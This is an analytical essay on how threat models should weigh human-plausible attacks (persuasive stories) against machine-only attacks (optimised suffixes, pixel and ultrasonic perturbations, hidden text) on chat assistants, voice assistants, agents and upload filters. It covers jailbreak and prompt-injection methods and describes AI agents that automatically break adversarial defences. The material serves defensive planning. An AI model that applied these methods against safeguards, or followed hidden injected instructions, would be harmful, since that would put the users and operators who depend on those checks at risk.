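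Defences that work against machine-only inputs are more likely to work against human-plausible ones if they check the model's answer or action rather than its input. Detailed instructions for making a weapon are just as harmful whether the attacker got them with a story or a machine-generated suffix, and a classifier that reads the answer can block both. The attacker then has to disguise the answer too, which may make the answer less useful.

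Few experiments test the same current model on both human-plausible and machine-only inputs before and after adding a defence. Anthropic's figures allow a related comparison, between harmful requests from users and injections from third parties, and they suggest that a developer who measures how well a model handles one learns little about how well it handles the other. Without system prompts, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 handled almost the same share of harmful requests safely (96.9% and 96.7%), but Gray Swan's trained attacker succeeded in 9.70% of attempts on Fable 5 without probes, about 30 times its rate on Sonnet 5. Opus 5.5 refused malicious security requests less often than any other model compared, but it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test that Anthropic reports.

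## How much weight should a threat model give each kind?

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they can do and what limits them. The weight it should give each kind of input depends mostly on what the system exposes. Human-plausible inputs deserve more weight for a chat assistant and, by a smaller margin, for a voice assistant in a shared room. Machine-only inputs deserve more weight for an upload filter. They also deserve more for an unattended agent until its operator removes hidden text from what the agent reads.

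### Past misuse, the worst case or exposure

One position is that defenders should prepare for the attacks people actually use. Apruzzese and colleagues' phishing pages support this, and so does a case NIST describes. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks and fraudulently claim unemployment benefits. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures of somebody else, and NIST doesn't mention any optimised perturbations.

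Misuse records leave out any misuse that nobody noticed. They also show only how attackers responded to past defences, and attackers may change their methods when the defences change.

Others plan for the worst case, because a defender can't count on attackers being lazy. NIST acknowledges that white-box attacks rest on strong assumptions, but defends studying them because they show how well a system withstands the strongest attacker. *Claudini* argues that anyone who proposes a defence should at least let AI agents search for ways to break it.

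But an attacker with that much access often has an easier option. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* discusses attackers who alter a medical scan to make an AI system give the wrong diagnosis. Anyone who could do that undetected could more easily change the patient's record. Worst-case tests are therefore useful for comparing two defences, but they are a poor basis for dividing a budget between two kinds of attack.

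A defender can also start from the deployment, asking who can send inputs, who sees the outputs, whether an attacker can get the parameters, and what the system could do if it were fooled. This can reveal attacks that nobody has recorded and rule out attacks that need access no attacker has. But it shows only what attackers could do, so someone still has to estimate how many will try.

A defender can combine all three approaches, using misuse records to estimate how many attacks to expect, worst-case tests to estimate how often they could succeed, and a review of the deployment to estimate how much harm a successful attack could do.

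### How official lists treat the two classes

The best-known official lists of attacks don't weigh human-plausible inputs against machine-only ones, because they don't sort attacks by what a person would notice. NIST's March 2025 taxonomy lists optimised strings alongside handwritten role-play and prompts written by another model as ways for users to attack generative models. It lists hiding the text as one of several techniques for attacks in which third parties plant instructions. NIST also writes that it "deliberately leaves aside" how organisations should make decisions about AI in light of these attacks.

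MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, comes closer to weighting by observed misuse. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes a field, added that September, that grades each technique by the evidence for its use. The field separates techniques that have worked only in academic research, which it calls "feasible", from those with stronger evidence, so a defender can set the first group aside. However, the grades don't show how often attackers use a technique or how much harm it does.

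MITRE's ATLAS catalogue grew from 66 techniques in October 2025 to 84 in November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. In May, MITRE (2026) also described scenarios that let defenders practise against realistic attacks. The first scenarios included prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that works on software security, publishes a ranked list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. The current edition, OWASP (2026), came out in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year in a row.

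For this edition, OWASP also compared the practitioners' votes with records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 records, and that 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten based on these records alone. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to stop injections, so that fewer successful ones reach a public database.

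That may be right, but prompt injection would also have a low count if practitioners overestimated it. Data on blocked attempts would help distinguish these explanations. The records are also an imperfect measure of attacks, because a vulnerability database lists known flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them.

OWASP's ranking of prompt injection as the top risk doesn't help to weigh human-plausible inputs against machine-only ones either. OWASP defines prompt injection much more broadly than this comparison does, as any input from a user or an attacker that changes a model's behaviour in ways its developer didn't intend. Invicti (2026) reports that the new edition extends the entry to attacks that cross between media, such as text and images. A persuasive story, white text on a white page and an altered photograph can therefore all count as prompt injection.

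### What attackers can reach

Researchers often assume that attackers have more access than most companies give them. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry. They asked what outsiders could see or change, and compared the answers with what research papers assume about six kinds of attack, including evasion, in which the attacker changes an input to get a wrong answer.

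Outsiders had the access needed for white-box evasion in 4.1% of cases and for black-box evasion in 34.6%. These shares are probably slightly too low, because they include participants who skipped some questions.

Companies tended to allow outsiders either few or no queries, or an unlimited number. Outsiders could send no queries in 36.5% of cases, fewer than 100 in about 16%, and an unlimited number in about another 16%. Only 4.8% of participants reported a limit between 100 and 1,000, yet eight of the 11 black-box attacks in the comparison needed that many queries.

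This mismatch is only partly reassuring, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more, and those made up about 24% of the sample. Grosse and colleagues add that companies can easily change a query limit, so a security assessment shouldn't depend on one.

The survey didn't distinguish between human-plausible and machine-only inputs. Someone who can query a system can try either kind, but the most reliable pixel and sound attacks require the model's parameters, which few companies made public. The 4.1% probably understates this risk, because 48.1% of participants started with a third party's model and trained it further. If the original model is public, an attacker can use it to build an attack that may also work on the version trained further.

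Companies may not have considered security when deciding how much access to give outsiders. Grosse and colleagues found no statistically significant link between how much participants knew about AI security and how much access they gave.

The survey is a limited guide to 2026. Most participants worked for companies based in Europe or North America, and it excluded people who only used products such as ChatGPT. The answers also date from the spring and summer of 2023, before agents were common. A new survey would probably find many more systems that read text written by strangers.

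### A simple calculation

A defender can combine these estimates by calculating an expected loss for each class and adding the two together:

expected loss = attempts × success rate × harm per success

Suppose, using invented numbers, a service faces 10,000 human-plausible attempts a year, 2% of them succeed, and each success causes 1 unit of harm. It also faces 10 machine-only attempts, of which 60% succeed. Each of those successes causes 20 units of harm because the attackers choose valuable targets.

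| Situation | Loss from human-plausible inputs | Loss from machine-only inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10,000 × 0.02 × 1 = 200 | 10 × 0.6 × 20 = 120 | 320 |
| A defence halves the success rate of human-plausible inputs | 10,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 100 | 120 | 220 |
| 100 attackers then switch to machine-only inputs, with 1 unit of harm per success | 9,900 × 0.01 × 1 = 99 | 120 + 100 × 0.6 × 1 = 180 | 279 |

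With 10 machine-only attempts, human-plausible inputs cause the larger total loss, even though one machine-only attempt causes 600 times as much expected harm as one human-plausible attempt. But the number of machine-only attempts is the least certain number in the calculation, because investigators rarely recognise these attacks and can't tell whether there were 10 or 17. If there were 17, machine-only inputs would cause the larger loss, at 204.

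The defence saves 100 units if attackers don't react, but only 41 if 100 of them switch to machine-only inputs. If about 170 switched, only 1.7% of the attackers using human-plausible inputs, the service would lose as much as before. Real attackers can't all switch so easily, because a pixel attack takes skills and access that a story doesn't. Even so, a developer who strengthens one defence should test the other kind of attack again.

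Reducing the harm of successful attacks has an advantage over reducing the success rate of one kind of attack, because it still applies to attackers who switch to the other kind. If the developer halved the harm of every success, for example by restricting what an agent may do, the original loss would fall from 320 to 160.

Under expected loss, one disaster counts the same as many small harms with the same total. A bank might reasonably pay extra to avoid the disaster. This is a good reason to give worst-case attacks some extra weight, even if they are rare.

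*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* uses a similar calculation to decide whether a company should buy a hardened model despite its lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. If a successful attack costs as much as an ordinary mistake, the two models do equally well when:

p = z / A

If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the hardened model is worth using only if it gives up less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Adversarial training has reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 7.9 points, so attacks would have to make up about 8.3% of inputs to justify a loss of that size.

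If a successful attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the same method gives a very different threshold of about 0.09%. Neither threshold includes the cost of training the hardened model. The paper advises most companies against buying a hardened model, but makes exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products.

### Four deployments

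For a chat assistant, human-plausible inputs deserve the most weight. The attacker is usually the user, who can try one story after another and doesn't have to hide anything. Misuse records suggest that most attempts use such inputs, and fluent prompts also work better than gibberish on recent closed models. Gibberish deserves more weight if the company runs an open model or relies on a public safety classifier, because an attacker can then search for strings that work on an exact copy of the model or classifier.

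**A voice assistant in a shared room.** Human-plausible inputs deserve more weight here too, though the case is less clear. Anyone with a voice or a loudspeaker can try a spoken command, while engineered sounds may not work after travelling across a room. The same 2023 paper on managing risk includes an attack on voice identification that apparently needed a room of known size and contents, with the loudspeaker at a set distance from the microphone.

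People in the room may hear a spoken command and cancel it, but they can't hear an ultrasonic one. If a voice assistant can unlock a door or send money without asking for confirmation, a threat model should give ultrasonic commands about as much weight as ordinary speech.

For an unattended agent, a threat model should give more weight to machine-only inputs, mainly because of hidden text. Criminals have already hidden instructions for AI systems in emails and CVs, where a recipient might notice visible ones.

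Once the operator deletes hidden text, human-plausible inputs, such as a convincing bill with the wrong account number, probably deserve the most weight. Altered pictures also deserve a lot of weight if the agent runs on an open model or one closely related to it. Otherwise, they are a smaller risk than text, because they rarely transfer between models well enough to control what an agent does.

For an upload filter, a threat model should give machine-only inputs more weight than human-plausible ones. An attacker can't persuade software that only compares pictures or sound with a list of forbidden files, so they have to change something the software registers. Most of the weight should go to crude edits like those video pirates make. These edits are closer to machine-only inputs than to human-plausible ones, because viewers can't tell what the edits do to the filter.

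Small pixel changes also deserve more weight here than for a chat assistant. The uploader may be able to send many versions and learn from each rejection, and the file reaches the filter without passing through a camera. The website can make it harder to learn from rejections by limiting uploads or delaying its decisions.

An upload filter is also one of the few systems that might receive enough attacks to justify adversarial training. Staff can estimate what share of uploads are attacks by carefully checking a random sample of the filter's decisions. If the filter uses a language model to judge captions or appeals, human-plausible inputs become a serious risk again, because a user could give that model a false excuse.

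### What could shift the weights

Machine-only inputs become more dangerous when an attacker can download a model that resembles the target. NIST warns that attackers can use open models to build strings that transfer to closed ones. In later tests, such strings rarely worked on leading closed models, but pictures and recordings often transferred between closely related models. A company that publishes a small version of its commercial model, or builds its product on a public one, should therefore give these attacks more weight.

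AI systems that write attack code could also make machine-only attacks more common, because attackers would need less expertise. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break 75 implementations of defences against small image changes. Of these, 51 were real implementations, including researchers' original code, and 24 were simplified versions from a course. An agent succeeded if its attack cut the defended model's accuracy below half its normal level.

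The agents followed the steps that a human expert would take:

1. Get the defended model to run on an image.
2. Rewrite it so that the program can calculate gradients.
3. Try a single step in the direction of the gradient.
4. Extend this to an attack with many steps.

On the real code, the best agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences (21%). It completed the first step for 31 defences and the second for 22, so it failed more often on untidy code than on the attack itself. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow. On the simplified defences, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 (75%).

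The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At those prices, someone could afford to attack every defence on the list and keep whatever worked. In early 2025, an expert would probably still have broken more of the defences.

Since then, AI agents have also invented attack methods. The agents in *Claudini* developed their methods on models unrelated to the target, by training those methods to make a model output random tokens. The methods succeeded 100% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) extends this kind of automated research to finding weaknesses in agents already in use.

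An attacker can reuse a method from *Claudini* on a new target without inventing another, but still needs the target's parameters to run the search. Making expertise easier to obtain therefore matters most for open models and public classifiers, where attackers already have the access and lacked only the skill. It may shift the balance between the two kinds of input less for closed models, because AI also writes better stories and pretexts.

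The third change is that agents increasingly read material that no person sees, so attackers have little reason to disguise or hide an instruction. The harm then depends on whether the model follows the instruction and what it can do. In OWASP's 2026 ranking, practitioners moved excessive agency (giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs) from sixth place to third. OWASP also recommends limiting what a model can do once an injection succeeds.
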